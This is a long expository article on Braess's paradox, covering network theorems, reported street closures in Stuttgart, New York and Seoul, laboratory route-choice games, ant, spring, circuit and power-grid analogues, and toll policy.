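The theorem allows the demand to be chosen after the network is known. Fotakis, Kaporis and colleagues (2016) point out in *Resolving Braess’s Paradox in Random Networks* that the proofs choose a demand that produces the paradox, and that Roughgarden asked what happens when demand is random too. In the four-node network, the bridge slows travellers only within a middle range of demand. The theorem does not establish how wide the corresponding range is in a large network, or whether ordinary traffic would fall within it.

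The set of closures is also large. Suppose the first two groups each contain a tenth of the nodes and the third contains the rest. About 34 percent of the links join different groups, so the planner would have to close about a third of the network. Whether closing that many links helps is a very different question from whether adding one link does harm. Zverovich suspects that adding a single link to a large network rarely causes the paradox, but leaves the question open.

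Fotakis and colleagues also observe that the earlier proofs don't show how to find the best closures. They give a method for finding nearly the best ones in many such networks, using the same feature that causes the paradox: crossing the middle takes almost no time. They replace the middle with zero-delay links from each neighbour of the origin to each neighbour of the destination, solve the much smaller problem that results, and adapt the solution to the full network.

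#### Do road networks meet the conditions?

Valiant and Roughgarden's theorem requires a dense network. In a network of 10,000 nodes, each node would need more than 100 links, whereas a road junction usually has three or four. In 2010, Chung and Young reduced the requirement to a multiple of the logarithm of the number of nodes. For 10,000 nodes, that logarithm is about 9.

Chung, Young and Zhao went further by allowing the average number of links per node to stay constant as the network grows, provided that the nodes next to the origin and destination have many links. They also allowed travel times to rise at an increasing rate as traffic grows. They mainly require the network to be an expander, meaning that every group of nodes has many neighbours outside the group, until the group and its neighbours make up more than half of the network.

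Chung and colleagues note that the internet and power grids have been found to have this expansion property, and conclude that the paradox can occur in networks people use every day. But a street map fits this pattern poorly. If we cut a square grid of 10,000 junctions down the middle, each half has 5,000 junctions but only 100 neighbours in the other half. A driver crossing a city also cannot count on the middle of the trip taking almost no time.

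The theorem also requires the origin and the destination to have about the same number of links. Chung and colleagues show why with a network whose origin has far fewer links than its destination. The traffic needed to congest the destination's links would first cause enormous delays at the origin, so the paradox occurs only at travel times far longer than in the balanced case. A suburb with two exits and a city centre with fifty entrances would be unbalanced in this way.

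### Streets that cities closed

Burke, Scott and Bui (2015) note that the paradox is rarely recorded on real roads. To show that closing a road ended the paradox, a city would need journey times on all the affected routes before and after the closure, and would need to know that nothing else had changed.

#### Stuttgart

The oldest case is a street closure in the centre of Stuttgart in the 1960s. Nagurney and Nagurney trace the story to a 1969 work by W. Knödel. In this version, the city added a street to relieve traffic, but congestion grew worse, and traffic improved after the authorities closed the street again. In Murchland's 1970 version, as Moreira and Zverovich summarise it, large road investments brought no improvement until the city closed a cross-street. According to Burke and colleagues, drivers' complaints led the city to remove the new road.

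The retellings by Nagurney and Nagurney and by Moreira and Zverovich contain no traffic counts or journey times. Another possible explanation is that closing the cross-street meant main-street traffic no longer had to stop for crossing or turning vehicles, which could have made the main street quicker at any given flow. In Braess's paradox, the remaining roads keep the same travel-time functions, and only the division of traffic changes.

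#### 42nd Street

New York's transportation commissioner closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990. Nagurney and Nagurney cite an article by Gina Kolata in *The New York Times*, which reported that the expected traffic jam never came and that traffic flow improved. *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, from HEGL, a mathematics laboratory at Heidelberg University, says more cautiously that traffic "seemed to flow better than before".

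Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year, when fewer people travel to work in Manhattan. Drivers may also have stayed away because they expected a traffic jam. An equilibrium describes traffic after drivers have had time to try other routes, and a single day gives them little chance to do so. What happened during the closure is consistent with Braess's paradox, but lower demand would also explain it.

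New York made a longer-lasting change in 2009, when it turned part of Broadway into a pedestrian plaza. Nagurney and Nagurney report that traffic improved in parts. Traffic could still have worsened on other streets, so this is a weaker result than in Braess's example, where closing the bridge shortens every trip.

#### Seoul

In 1999 Seoul closed one of its three main traffic tunnels for maintenance. Nagurney and Nagurney, citing a 2006 newspaper article by John Vidal, report that traffic flowed better. The city later demolished the elevated Cheonggyecheon motorway into the centre and restored the stream beneath it. According to the same account, traffic improved again.

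The motorway case is hard to interpret because Seoul also reorganised its bus network and expanded its bus lanes in July 2004, the year after demolition began. Some drivers may have switched to public transport, travelled at other times or stopped making the trip.

A different effect, the Downs–Thomson paradox, could also be involved. Expanding a road can draw passengers away from public transport, whose operator then cuts services, until travellers on both are worse off. Removing the road could reverse the process. The effect requires only one road and one railway or bus line, not a Wheatstone network.

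#### Fewer drivers or better routes?

People often confuse Braess's paradox with induced demand. *Braess's paradox and generated traffic*, by the consultancy Veitch Lister, treats the two as separate phenomena. Induced demand can also work in reverse, when closing a road makes some people give up their trips.

Traffic counts could help to show whether a closure improved traffic by ending Braess's paradox or by making some drivers give up their trips. If people travel more when trips are quicker, the total number of trips should rise in the first case and fall in the second. A planner would need counts for all the routes between the affected places, since drivers might have moved from one street to another. The counts should preferably cover several months and include a comparison area that the closure did not affect.

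### Models of real cities

In a computer model, researchers can close one road while keeping demand and every other road the same. Fisk and Pallottino did this kind of work for Winnipeg in 1981. Nagurney and Nagurney report that Fisk and Pallottino's examples showed the paradox could occur in a real city's network. The 1981 article's title includes the phrase "empirical evidence", but the evidence consists of calculated equilibria, not observations of drivers before and after a closure.

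In 2008, Youn, Gastner and Jeong modelled traffic in Boston, New York and London, closing streets one at a time and recalculating the equilibrium. Most closures lengthened trips or made no difference, but each city had some streets whose closure shortened the modelled trips.

The price of anarchy in these models peaks at about 1.3, so closing streets could shorten the average trip by at most about 23 percent, and closing a single street may shorten it by far less.

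Each model also covers only drivers travelling from one origin to one destination. A street that slows those drivers may be useful to people making other trips, so this evidence alone is not enough for a city to decide to close it. To find out whether closing it would help the city as a whole, a planner would have to repeat the calculation with all the main origins and destinations and check the predicted flows against traffic counts.

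## Laboratory tests with people, springs, circuits and power lines

In a laboratory, an experimenter can open or close the bridge and keep everything else the same, whereas when a city closes a street, the number of drivers and the conditions on other roads may change too. Experiments with people test whether travellers settle into the equilibrium even when it leaves them worse off. Experiments with springs, circuits and power lines involve no choices, so they test only whether the equations describe a real network.

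### A game with a limited number of players

The theory treats traffic as a continuum, in which one driver has almost no effect on the others. A laboratory group may have only 18 people, so each player's choice noticeably changes the others' costs. The players are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them can reduce their own cost by switching paths alone, counting the congestion they would add to the new path.

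Several experiments use the same costs, in points instead of minutes. Links 1 and 5 each cost a player 10 points for every player on the link, links 2 and 4 always cost 210 points, and the bridge is free. *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) gives the equilibria for 18 players. With the bridge closed, 9 players take each path, which costs each of them 90 + 210 = 300 points. Switching would make a player the tenth on the other path and cost 310. With the bridge open, all 18 take the zigzag path, which costs each of them 180 + 180 = 360 points. Going back to an old path alone would cost a player 390.

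The zigzag path is a dominant choice in this game: it is cheaper whatever the others do. A player at u can pay 210 for link 2, or cross the bridge and pay for link 5, which costs 180 if everyone uses it and less otherwise. Link 1 is better than link 4 at the origin for the same reason. With more than 20 players, link 5 can cost 210 or more, so the best choice depends on what the others do, but the bridge can still do harm.

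| Players | Cost, bridge closed | Players on the bridge at equilibrium | Cost, bridge open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 | 10 | 200 |
| 18 | 300 | 18 | 360 |
| 20 | 310 | 20 | 400 |
| 24 | 330 | 16 to 18 | 400 to 420 |
| 40 | 410 | 0 to 2 | 410 to 420 |

The continuum formula gives a harmful range of between 14 and 42 players, which matches the table. The groups of 24 and 40 have several equilibria because one player changes a link's cost by 10 points, which can make switching routes unprofitable.

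Closing the bridge makes the game harder to play. With 18 players, the game then has 48,620 equilibria, one for each possible set of 9 players on the upper path, and nobody tells the players which path to take. With the bridge open, there is only one equilibrium, and players do not need to guess what others will do.

### Experiments with students

In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (2009), Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues tested this game on six groups of 18 American students. Three groups played 40 rounds with the bridge closed and then 40 with it open, and the other three did the reverse. In each round, players earned a fixed sum minus the cost of their trip, and then learned how many people had taken each path.

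With the bridge closed, an average of 9.02 players took the upper path and 8.98 the lower, almost exactly as predicted. With it open, an average of 14.82 players took the zigzag path, compared with a prediction of 18. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) reprints these averages, which cover all 40 rounds. Use of the zigzag path rose gradually over those rounds, and by the last one, according to Aoki and colleagues, every player in all six groups was crossing the bridge. The order in which the groups played the two networks made no difference.

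The rise was slow for a game in which one choice is always best. Players could have found that choice before the first round by comparing link 2 with link 5, but many probably learned it from their results.

#### Would the players choose to have the bridge?

Aoki and colleagues repeated the game with 144 Japanese students in eight groups of 18. Each group played 40 rounds with the bridge closed, 40 with it open and 40 with it closed again. The students earned 400 points a round minus their travel cost, and took home an average of 4,302 yen for about two hours. With the bridge open, traffic again moved towards the zigzag path, although a few players used the old paths until the end. All 144 students earned less in the rounds with the bridge open than in the first 40.

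Before the bridge opened, Aoki and colleagues showed the 144 players the new network and asked whether they would prefer to play next with or without the bridge. The bridge was the choice of 83 players. After 40 rounds with it, only 10 wanted to keep it. The players had learned that the bridge was bad for them, but while it was open, each player still did better by using it.

The experiment also tested whether people cling to a bridge they have paid for. In two of the groups, Aoki and colleagues collected money from the players who wanted the bridge and told them their contributions had opened it. Six of those 36 players still wanted it after 40 rounds, compared with 1 of 36 in the control groups. The numbers are small, but people who have voted and paid for a new road may be slower to admit it does harm.

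#### Varying the demand

Rapoport, Mak and Zwick (2006) kept the costs the same and changed the number of players to 10, 20 or 40. The theory predicts that the bridge helps 10 players and harms 20, and that almost nobody in a group of 40 uses it. Aoki and colleagues describe the results for twelve 20-player groups of Hong Kong students. All the groups moved to the zigzag path, which cost each player 400 points, although an even split between the old paths would have cost 310. The experimenters subtracted travel costs from a fixed reward of 490 points, so the players earned half of what they could have.

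The trip in this experiment costs 29 percent more with the bridge, but players' earnings fall by 50 percent because the cost is subtracted from a reward. The loss therefore looks larger than it would on a road. This gives players a strong reason to look for a way out of the equilibrium, which makes the experiment a demanding test of the prediction that they will not find one.

#### A larger network and less information

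In the four-node game, when the bridge is closed, players can work out everyone's choices from their own cost. Real drivers know much less about other roads, so Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, used a network that let players deduce less. It consists of two Wheatstone networks side by side, with the same origin and destination. The two links that clog in one network each cost 20 points per player on the link, and those in the other cost 10. The other outer links cost 130 points each, and both bridges are free.

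In equilibrium with the bridges closed, 3 players take each old path of the steeper network and 6 take each old path of the other, at a cost of 190 points. In equilibrium with the bridges open, 6 players take one zigzag path and 12 take the other, at a cost of 240.

Ten groups of 18 students at the University of Arizona played 60 rounds with the bridges open and then 60 with them closed. The students earned an average of $15.57, plus $5 for attending. After each round, players in five groups learned how many people had taken each path. Players in the other five learned only how many others had taken their own path and how much they had earned.

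In the last ten rounds with the bridges open, about 15.8 of the 18 players crossed a bridge in the groups with full information, and 14.9 in the groups with less. Players with less information moved towards the equilibrium more slowly, which helped them earn 11 percent more over all 60 rounds than players who knew everyone's choices.

The players' earnings give the average cost of a trip over all rounds. The figures below for Aoki and colleagues are averages across all eight groups and exclude the final 40 rounds.

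| Experiment | Closed, predicted | Closed, observed | Open, predicted | Open, observed | Predicted rise | Observed rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoki and colleagues | 300 | 305 | 360 | 348 | 20% | 14% |
| Gisches and Rapoport, full information | 190 | 199 | 240 | 233 | 26% | 17% |
| Gisches and Rapoport, own path only | 190 | 197 | 240 | 227 | 26% | 16% |

The harm was smaller than predicted for two reasons. First, some players stayed on the old paths when the bridge was open, which reduced traffic on links 1 and 5. If 17 players take the zigzag path and one takes the upper path, that player pays 390 points instead of 360, but each of the others saves 10. Second, when the bridge was closed, the groups rarely split evenly between the old paths, which raised the average cost. If all 18 players in the four-node game tossed a coin to choose between the old paths, a trip would cost an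 average of 305 points, which is what the Japanese students paid.

#### Individual players

The average flows come close to equilibrium even though individuals behave very differently. In a group that Gisches and Rapoport regard as typical, one player never changed path within either network, while four others changed in almost every round. In earlier experiments on networks like Braess's, players kept changing paths when the bridge was closed but seemed to stop after a while when it was open, according to *Braess paradox in a network with stochastic dynamics and fixed strategies* (2018). This difference makes sense, since players need to guess what others will do only when the bridge is closed.

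In *Network architecture and traffic flows*, Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009) also found that adding a link reduced players' earnings, as predicted. Traffic was close to equilibrium overall but deviated from it in some systematic ways. A simple reinforcement learning model, in which players become more likely to repeat choices that have paid well, reproduced the main features of these deviations. Players therefore do not need to understand the network to end up near the equilibrium.

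### Newer versions

Mark, Seale and colleagues (2017), in *The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities*, combined congestion with cost sharing, so an extra traveller on a route could either raise or lower the others' costs. Before the new link opened, players in nine of ten sessions coordinated on the best equilibrium. After it opened, many switched to a new route, coordination broke down, and individual travel costs rose by an average of 37 percent. This exceeds the one-third limit for affine costs, but that limit assumes that extra traffic never lowers a link's cost.

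Most experiments fit dozens of rounds into a couple of hours, which is unlike commuting. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) reviews a study in which participants instead chose a route through the five-link network each day in the messaging app WeChat.

Goodyear and colleagues replaced the 18 students with 18 copies of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and ran the game for 40 rounds. The average number on the bridge ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, depending on how the prompts presented earlier rounds. It was lowest when each copy received a full transcript of everyone's choices and its own earnings, and highest when each received a short summary of its own choices and how much more it could have earned. This range is too wide for the results to be evidence of how people would behave. Two standard learning algorithms put about 13.8 players on the bridge, close to the students'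 average of 14.8.

The researchers chose the costs in all these experiments, and in most of them they chose costs for which the theory predicts harm. The results therefore show how people respond to a harmful bridge, but not how many real bridges are harmful. The experiments also removed some ways of escaping the harm. Players could not stay at home or travel later, and Gisches and Rapoport did not let their players talk to one another. But students who see the cost of every link on a screen know more than drivers do, and may find the equilibrium sooner.

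### Travellers who accept a slightly slower route

Wardrop's definition of equilibrium assumes that drivers will switch routes to save even a second. Moreira and Zverovich describe a 2014 model by Di and co-authors in which travellers accept any route that takes only slightly longer than the quickest. The tolerated difference is called the "indifference band", and whether the paradox occurs depends on its width and on demand.

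Braess's example at a demand of 6 shows the effect of such a band. If Z units take the zigzag path and the rest divide equally between the old paths, the zigzag path is 13 − 6.5Z minutes quicker than the old ones (slower if this is negative). With no indifference band, Z must be 2 and every trip takes 92 minutes. If drivers tolerate a difference of up to 5 minutes, Z can stay anywhere between about 1.23 and 2.77, and the average trip takes between 87.5 and 97.8 minutes. Even the lowest of these averages exceeds the 83 minutes with the bridge closed, where a 5-minute band would add at most 0.2 minutes to the average.

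If drivers tolerate a difference of 13 minutes, they may never start using the bridge, and the harm may not occur. But the harm could also be worse than in the ordinary equilibrium, because drivers already on the zigzag path would have less reason to leave it. A model with a wide band therefore predicts a range of outcomes, and which one occurs depends on where the traffic started.

In other models, drivers want the quickest route but misjudge travel times. If each driver's error is random, some drivers always end up on slower paths, so traffic spreads out more than in Wardrop's equilibrium.

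Either idea could explain why some students stayed on the old paths. A player alone on the upper path in the 18-player game pays 390 points and would save only 30 by switching to the zigzag path, which is easy to overlook or ignore. But neither a fixed tolerance nor a fixed error rate explains why the number of students on the old paths kept falling. The tolerance or the error rate would have to shrink with experience, which a learning model describes more directly.

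The individual choices are also evidence against the idea that everyone makes errors at the same rate. In the last ten rounds with the bridges open, players with full information chose an old path 12 percent of the time. If all 90 of them had done so independently at that rate, about 24 would have avoided the old paths in all ten rounds, but Gisches and Rapoport found that 43 did. A minority of players made most of the remaining old-path choices, and they may have been trying to show the others a better arrangement. Learning and differences between players therefore explain the data better than a general tolerance of slow routes.

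### Ants on a steel network

Students in these experiments earn money by reducing their own costs, whereas ants from one colony share an interest in moving everyone to a new nest quickly. In *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants*, Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) tested whether colonies of the Indian ant *Diacamma indicum* avoid the paradox.

When these ants move, a few leaders guide their nestmates to the new nest one at a time, going back for the next after each trip. Traffic therefore runs in both directions, and ants that meet on a narrow path hold each other up. The researchers built a network of stainless steel paths, with short, narrow segments as links 1 and 5 and long, wide ones as links 2 and 4. Eight colonies moved with the bridge and eight others without it. The colonies averaged about 95 adult females.

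Without the bridge, leaders used the two routes equally often. With it, they mostly took the route made of the two narrow segments, and the total moving time divided by the size of the colony was significantly higher.

Tests without a choice of route support congestion as the explanation. The eight colonies that moved without the bridge also moved along a path with only narrow segments and along one with only wide segments. The narrow path took longer than the network without the bridge, and the wide path took longest. The researchers had found suitable segment lengths by trial and error, so the experiment, like the one with the students, shows only that the paradox can occur.

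Bairagya and colleagues explain the leaders' choices without assuming that they compare travel times. In their model, a leader first wanders at random and is most likely to reach the nest by the shortest route. On later trips she repeats the route she has just found with probability p, and otherwise explores again. The best fit was p = 0.69, and simulated colonies with this value chose routes much as the real ones did. A habit that works well on uncrowded paths can produce the same result as selfish choice. This behaviour does not quite fit the definition of equilibrium, since a leader who repeats a familiar route has not checked that the others are slower.

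### Springs and strings

The forces on a weight hanging from a spring must balance, and the condition for balance has the same form as the condition for a traffic equilibrium. Joel Cohen and Paul Horowitz used this similarity in *Paradoxical Behaviour of Mechanical and Electrical Networks* (1991) to describe a device in which cutting a string lifts a weight.

In the device, one spring hangs from a hook. A short string connects its lower end to the top of a second spring, which holds the weight. Two longer safety strings are slack at first. One runs from the hook to the top of the lower spring, and the other runs from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight.

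Suppose each spring is 20 cm long with no load and stretches 2 cm for each newton of force. The linking string is 10 cm long, each safety string is 55 cm long, and the weight is 10 newtons, about as heavy as a litre of water.

1. Before the cut, both springs carry the full 10 newtons, so each is 40 cm long. The weight hangs 40 + 10 + 40 = 90 cm below the hook.
2. Cutting the linking string makes the weight drop for a moment, until the safety strings pull tight.
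3. The weight now hangs from two separate lines, each with one spring and one safety string. Each spring carries only 5 newtons and is 30 cm long.
4. The weight settles 30 + 55 = 85 cm below the hook, 5 cm higher than before.

The device is a Wheatstone network with the hook as the origin and the weight as the destination. The springs are links 1 and 5, the safety strings are links 2 and 4, and the linking string is the bridge. Force corresponds to traffic and length to travel time, so travel time rises linearly with traffic on the springs and is fixed on the strings. A slack string corresponds to an unused road, since the route through it is longer than the distance from the hook to the weight.

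The size of the weight corresponds to traffic demand. According to the formulas for a symmetric network, cutting the string lifts the weight only if it weighs between 8.33 and 25 newtons.

| Weight, newtons | Distance below hook, string intact | Distance below hook, string cut | Effect of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 cm | 80 cm | falls 10 cm |
| 8.33 | 83.3 cm | 83.3 cm | none |
| 10 | 90 cm | 85 cm | rises 5 cm |
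| 12.5 | 100 cm | 87.5 cm | rises 12.5 cm |
| 20 | 100 cm | 95 cm | rises 5 cm |
| 25 | 100 cm | 100 cm | none |

While the linking string is intact, increasing the weight from 12.5 to 25 newtons does not lower the load. The safety strings are tight in this range and take up the extra force, while the tension in the linking string falls. Travel time in the unit example stays constant between demands of 1 and 2 for the same reason. Real strings stretch a little, so the weight would sink slightly in practice.

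A working spring model confirms that the equations apply to springs and strings. It cannot show that drivers behave the same way, because forces move the hanging weight to its resting position, whereas traffic reaches equilibrium only if drivers notice quicker routes and take them.

### An electrical version

Cohen and Horowitz also described an electrical circuit, with resistors in place of the springs and Zener diodes in place of the strings. A Zener diode connected in reverse passes almost no current until the voltage across it reaches a certain value. It then holds the voltage close to that value regardless of the current, so it behaves like a road with a fixed travel time.

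For example, let links 1 and 5 be 1,000-ohm resistors, links 2 and 4 be diodes that hold 5 volts, and the bridge be a plain wire. A source sends 4 milliamps through the circuit. Without the wire, each branch carries 2 milliamps, and the voltage across the circuit is 2 + 5 = 7 volts. With the wire in place, all the current goes through both resistors, because each diode has only 4 volts across it and passes no current. The voltage across the circuit is then 4 + 4 = 8 volts, so adding the wire raises the voltage needed to drive the same current.

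The effect also appears if the source supplies a steady 8 volts instead of a steady current. The circuit then carries 4 milliamps with the wire and 6 without it, so removing the wire increases the current by half.

#### Why resistors alone are not enough

No circuit made only of ordinary resistors can behave this way. The voltage across a resistor is proportional to the current, so resistors correspond to roads whose travel time is proportional to traffic. Adding a link to a network of such roads never slows traffic.

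If we replace the diodes in the example with 500-ohm resistors, current in the wire flows from v to u, and adding the wire lowers the voltage needed to drive 4 milliamps, from 3 volts to about 2.67 volts. With the diodes, the current flows from u to v, the harmful direction.

#### Water in small channels

Slow-moving water in a very narrow channel behaves like current in a resistor, because its flow is proportional to the pressure. A fluid version of the paradox therefore needs at least one channel that follows a different law. Case and colleagues (2019), in *Braess's Paradox and Programmable Behaviour in Microfluidic Networks*, placed obstacles in part of a small network, which made the pressure drop there rise faster than the flow. The network had the Wheatstone layout, with two parallel channels and a third connecting them. Closing the connecting channel increased the total flow.

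### Power lines

In an alternating-current power grid, operators control how much power each station produces, but physical laws determine how that power divides among the lines. As long as no line is close to its limit, the power divides much like current among resistors. Each line's reactance, a property that grows with its length, plays the role of resistance.

Adding a line can still cause problems because each line has a limited capacity. Suppose a power station at o supplies 100 megawatts to a town at d. All four lines are of the same type and can each carry up to 60 megawatts, but links 1 and 5 are 10 km long and links 2 and 4 are 30 km long. The upper and lower paths are equally long, so each carries 50 megawatts and no line is overloaded.

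The operator then connects u and v with a line so short that its reactance is negligible. Power from o can now reach the middle of the network by a 10 km line or a 30 km line, and three quarters of it takes the shorter one. Power splits the same way between the middle and d, so links 1 and 5 now carry 75 megawatts each, well above their limit. If safety equipment switches them off, links 2 and 4 must each carry all 100 megawatts and will fail too.

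The new line overloads the network by shifting power from links 2 and 4 to links 1 and 5, just as Braess's bridge shifts traffic. The closest equivalent of travel time is the phase difference between o and d, which measures how far the alternating voltage at d lags behind that at o. The new line reduces this difference by a quarter, so this is not the paradox in its original sense. Power-grid researchers use the name more broadly for an added or strengthened line that makes the grid less able to carry its load.

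Power lines close to their limits no longer behave like resistors, because the power on a line grows more and more slowly as the phase difference increases. Witthaut and Timme showed in 2012 that, in simple models, adding a line can then stop the generators from staying in step and cause a power cut.

Schäfer and colleagues demonstrated the paradox in a laboratory-scale power grid in 2022, as Moreira and Zverovich report. Schäfer's group also simulated the German high-voltage grid in detail and found that planned extensions could produce the same effect. Grid planners can look for lines that would cause it before building them, because power flow depends on measurable properties of the equipment and not, as road traffic does, on what travellers know or prefer.

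## Deciding whether to keep, close or price the bridge

A planner who knows that a bridge can slow traffic can leave it open, close it, charge drivers to use it, or add capacity elsewhere. The best choice depends on demand, how demand varies, and what happens to the toll money.

### Three choices at one level of demand

In the unit example, where only links 1 and 5 slow down with traffic, the choices compare as follows at a demand of 0.75:

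| | Open, no toll | Closed | Open, with tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on each old path | 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Traffic on the zigzag path | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Travel time on the old paths | 1.75 | 1.375 | 1.5 |
| Travel time on the zigzag path | 1.5 | – | 1 |
| Average travel time | 1.5 | 1.375 | 1.333 |

The tolls in the last column equal the delay each driver causes others, so a driver's time plus toll on a link is a + 2bx, the same figure a controller would use. If the planner calculates the tolls from the optimal flows, drivers who minimise their own time plus tolls will produce those flows. Arthur Pigou proposed these marginal-cost tolls in 1920, and Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten later proved that they work in general networks.

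At a demand of 0.75, the optimum puts 0.5 units of traffic on each of links 1 and 5, so the toll on each link is 0.5, which is the amount of money a driver would pay to save 0.5 units of time. Each old path then takes 1.5 units of time and has a toll of 0.5, while the zigzag path takes 1 unit of time and has tolls totalling 1. Time and tolls add up to 2 on every path, so no driver has a reason to switch.

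Closing the bridge does less well than tolling it because closure leaves links 1 and 5 underused. With the bridge closed, each carries 0.375. If one driver could move from the upper path to the zigzag path, that driver would save 0.625 and delay the others by a total of only 0.375. Moving more drivers would keep reducing total travel time until link 5 carried 0.5, when the saving and the delay would be equal. Tolls let drivers switch only up to that point.

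### When pricing makes the bridge worth having

In heavier traffic, even a controller choosing every driver's route would leave the bridge empty, so tolls cannot make it useful. This explains why Pas and Principio found in *Braess' Paradox* that, for some parameters, the new link reduces total travel time only if drivers pay marginal-cost tolls, while for others it doesn't help even with those tolls.

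A controller uses the bridge up to half the demand at which drivers would abandon it. The best choice therefore changes at these levels:

| Demand, unit example | Demand, Braess's example | Choice with the lowest average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | below 1.82 | Keep the bridge open. Tolls would not improve the flows. |
| 0.5 to 0.67 | 1.82 to 2.58 | Charge tolls. Without them, keep the bridge open. |
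| 0.67 to 1 | 2.58 to 4.44 | Charge tolls. Without them, close the bridge. |
| 1 to 2 | 4.44 to 8.89 | Close the bridge, or charge enough to empty it. |
| above 2 | above 8.89 | It makes no difference, because nobody uses the bridge. |

Braess's example, with a demand of 6, falls in the fourth row. At that demand, closing the bridge achieves everything tolls could, without the expense of collecting them.

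### One toll for every level of demand

Marginal-cost tolls depend on traffic, so a planner who misjudges demand will set them wrongly. In the unit example, the correct toll on links 1 and 5 is 0.25 at a demand of 0.25. If demand turns out to be 0.75, that toll is too low to move anyone off the zigzag path, and the average trip still takes 1.5. Tolls can also be too high. The correct toll at a demand of 2 is 1, but at a demand of 0.5 it would empty the bridge and raise the average travel time from 1 to 1.25.

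Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017), in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, show that a planner can often avoid this problem with a toll that is optimal at every level of demand. Suppose travel times are affine, so that each link takes a + bx. At the optimum, the sum of a + 2bx over a path's links is the same for every path in use. The travel time on a link is half of a + 2bx plus half of a. Two paths in use therefore differ in travel time by half the difference in their fixed times, whatever the demand, and a constant toll can make up that difference.

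In the unit example, the fixed time is 1 on the old paths and 0 on the zigzag path, so the toll on the bridge is 0.5. The paper's introduction gives a toll of 1, but that would keep the bridge empty at every demand, and the paper's theorem gives 0.5. In Braess's example, the fixed times are 50 and 10, so the toll is worth 20 minutes. At a demand of 3, for instance, drivers at the optimum take 71 minutes on the old paths and 51 on the zigzag path, and the toll equals the difference.

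The method also works when the old paths differ. In the unequal network that Zverovich and Avineri studied, the fixed times are 38 on the upper path, 42 on the lower and 10 on the zigzag. Tolls of 16 on the bridge and 2 on link 2 give the optimum at every level of demand.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that such tolls exist in any network where every link takes a fixed time plus a multiple of the same power of its traffic. With fourth-power costs, the toll makes up four fifths of the difference in fixed times instead of half. For any other smooth, steadily rising cost curve of the usual convex kind, they construct a network of two parallel roads with no such toll. If roads form a loop, the tolls may have to include subsidies. In one of their examples, drivers can cross between u and v in both directions, and the planner would have to pay them to cross in at least one.

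### Objections to tolls

#### Who gets the money

The average of 1.333 includes only travel time, not tolls. At a demand of 0.75, tolls of 0.5 on links 1 and 5 raise each traveller's total cost to 2, from 1.5 when the bridge is open and free. Everyone is worse off unless the planner returns the money or spends it on something travellers value.

A toll on the bridge alone is easier to defend. It produces the same flows, but every traveller's time and toll add up to 1.5, so nobody loses even before a refund. The toll raises 0.125. If the planner shares this equally among all travellers, each bears a net cost of 1.333, compared with 1.375 if the bridge is closed. This advantage is small, so closing the bridge is better if collecting the toll uses up more than a quarter of the revenue.

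If travellers get nothing back from a toll, it affects them in the same way as a slower bridge. At a demand of 0.75, everyone's cost is lowest, at 1.375, once the toll reaches 0.625, when the bridge is empty and nobody pays. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, show that with affine costs, tolls that count as a cost to travellers never do better than closing the right links. With steeper costs, such tolls sometimes do much better.

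A toll on the bridge alone also has a disadvantage if people can decide not to travel, because it gives drivers on the old paths no reason to consider the delays they still cause one another. Tolls on links 1 and 5 give them that reason.

#### Who pays to cross

Travellers do not all value time equally. Suppose half the travellers in the example would pay twice as much as the others to save the same amount of time. At a toll of 0.5, exactly that half crosses the bridge. This is too many, and the average travel time is 1.344. Doubling the toll restores the optimum. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden study tolls for such mixed groups in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues credit them with proving that suitable tolls exist when all travellers share an origin and a destination.

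But only travellers from the group willing to pay more then get the quick trip, and that group may be richer. The others take 1.5, longer than the 1.375 they would take with the bridge closed. Equal refunds can compensate them, but a planner who cares about equal access may still prefer to close the bridge.

#### Directing some of the drivers

*Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) discusses routing a small part of the traffic centrally as an alternative to tolls. At a demand of 0.75, a controller can reach the optimum by sending two thirds of the drivers along the old paths and letting the rest take the zigzag path. Directing only one third gives an average travel time of 1.375, the same as closing the bridge.

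The drivers who follow instructions do badly, though. In the second case their trip takes 1.625, while everyone else's takes 1.25. Without any direction their trip would take only 1.5, so the controller would need some way to make them comply or to reward them.

### Demand that changes over the day

A bridge that slows travellers in the rush hour may save them time at night, so the planner has to add up its effects over all levels of demand to decide whether to keep it.

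Verbree and Cherukuri propose two measures. One adds up the time a path saves each traveller across levels of demand, giving every level the same weight. The other first multiplies each saving by the number of travellers. The totals below are for the unit example over demands from 0 to 2.

| Policy | Total, each demand weighted equally | Total, weighted by number of travellers |
|---|---|---|
| Always open, no toll | 3 | 3.67 |
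| Always closed | 3 | 3.33 |
| Closed only when demand is above 2/3 | 2.67 | 3.26 |
| Always open, bridge toll of 0.5 | 2.65 | 3.25 |

The first column shows no difference between an open and a closed bridge, but the second shows that closing it is better. Verbree and Cherukuri prove that this pattern is general. On the equal-weight measure, a path never does harm overall, because it cannot increase the area under the graph of travel time. If drivers don't need the path at the highest demand in the range, its savings and losses cancel out. On the second measure, the losses count for more because they affect more people, so the path does harm over any such range unless nobody ever needs it.

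The second measure is more useful to a planner because it gives the total time people spend travelling, but its result still depends on where the range of demand ends. In the unit example, the bridge's savings and losses balance exactly if the range ends at 1, and the bridge saves time overall if the range ends lower.

Both measures also give equal weight to every level of demand, although real roads experience some levels for longer than others. Suppose demand is 0.4 for 20 hours a day and 1 for the other 4 hours. Over the day, the average trip takes 1.2 with the bridge always open and 1.3 with it always closed. Closing the bridge permanently is a mistake here, even though keeping it open lengthens rush-hour trips by a third.

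Closing the bridge only in the rush hour cuts the average to 1.03. A timed closure is better than a permanent one if demand regularly falls below the level at which the bridge starts to slow traffic. If demand is always above that level, a permanent closure works just as well and is simpler.

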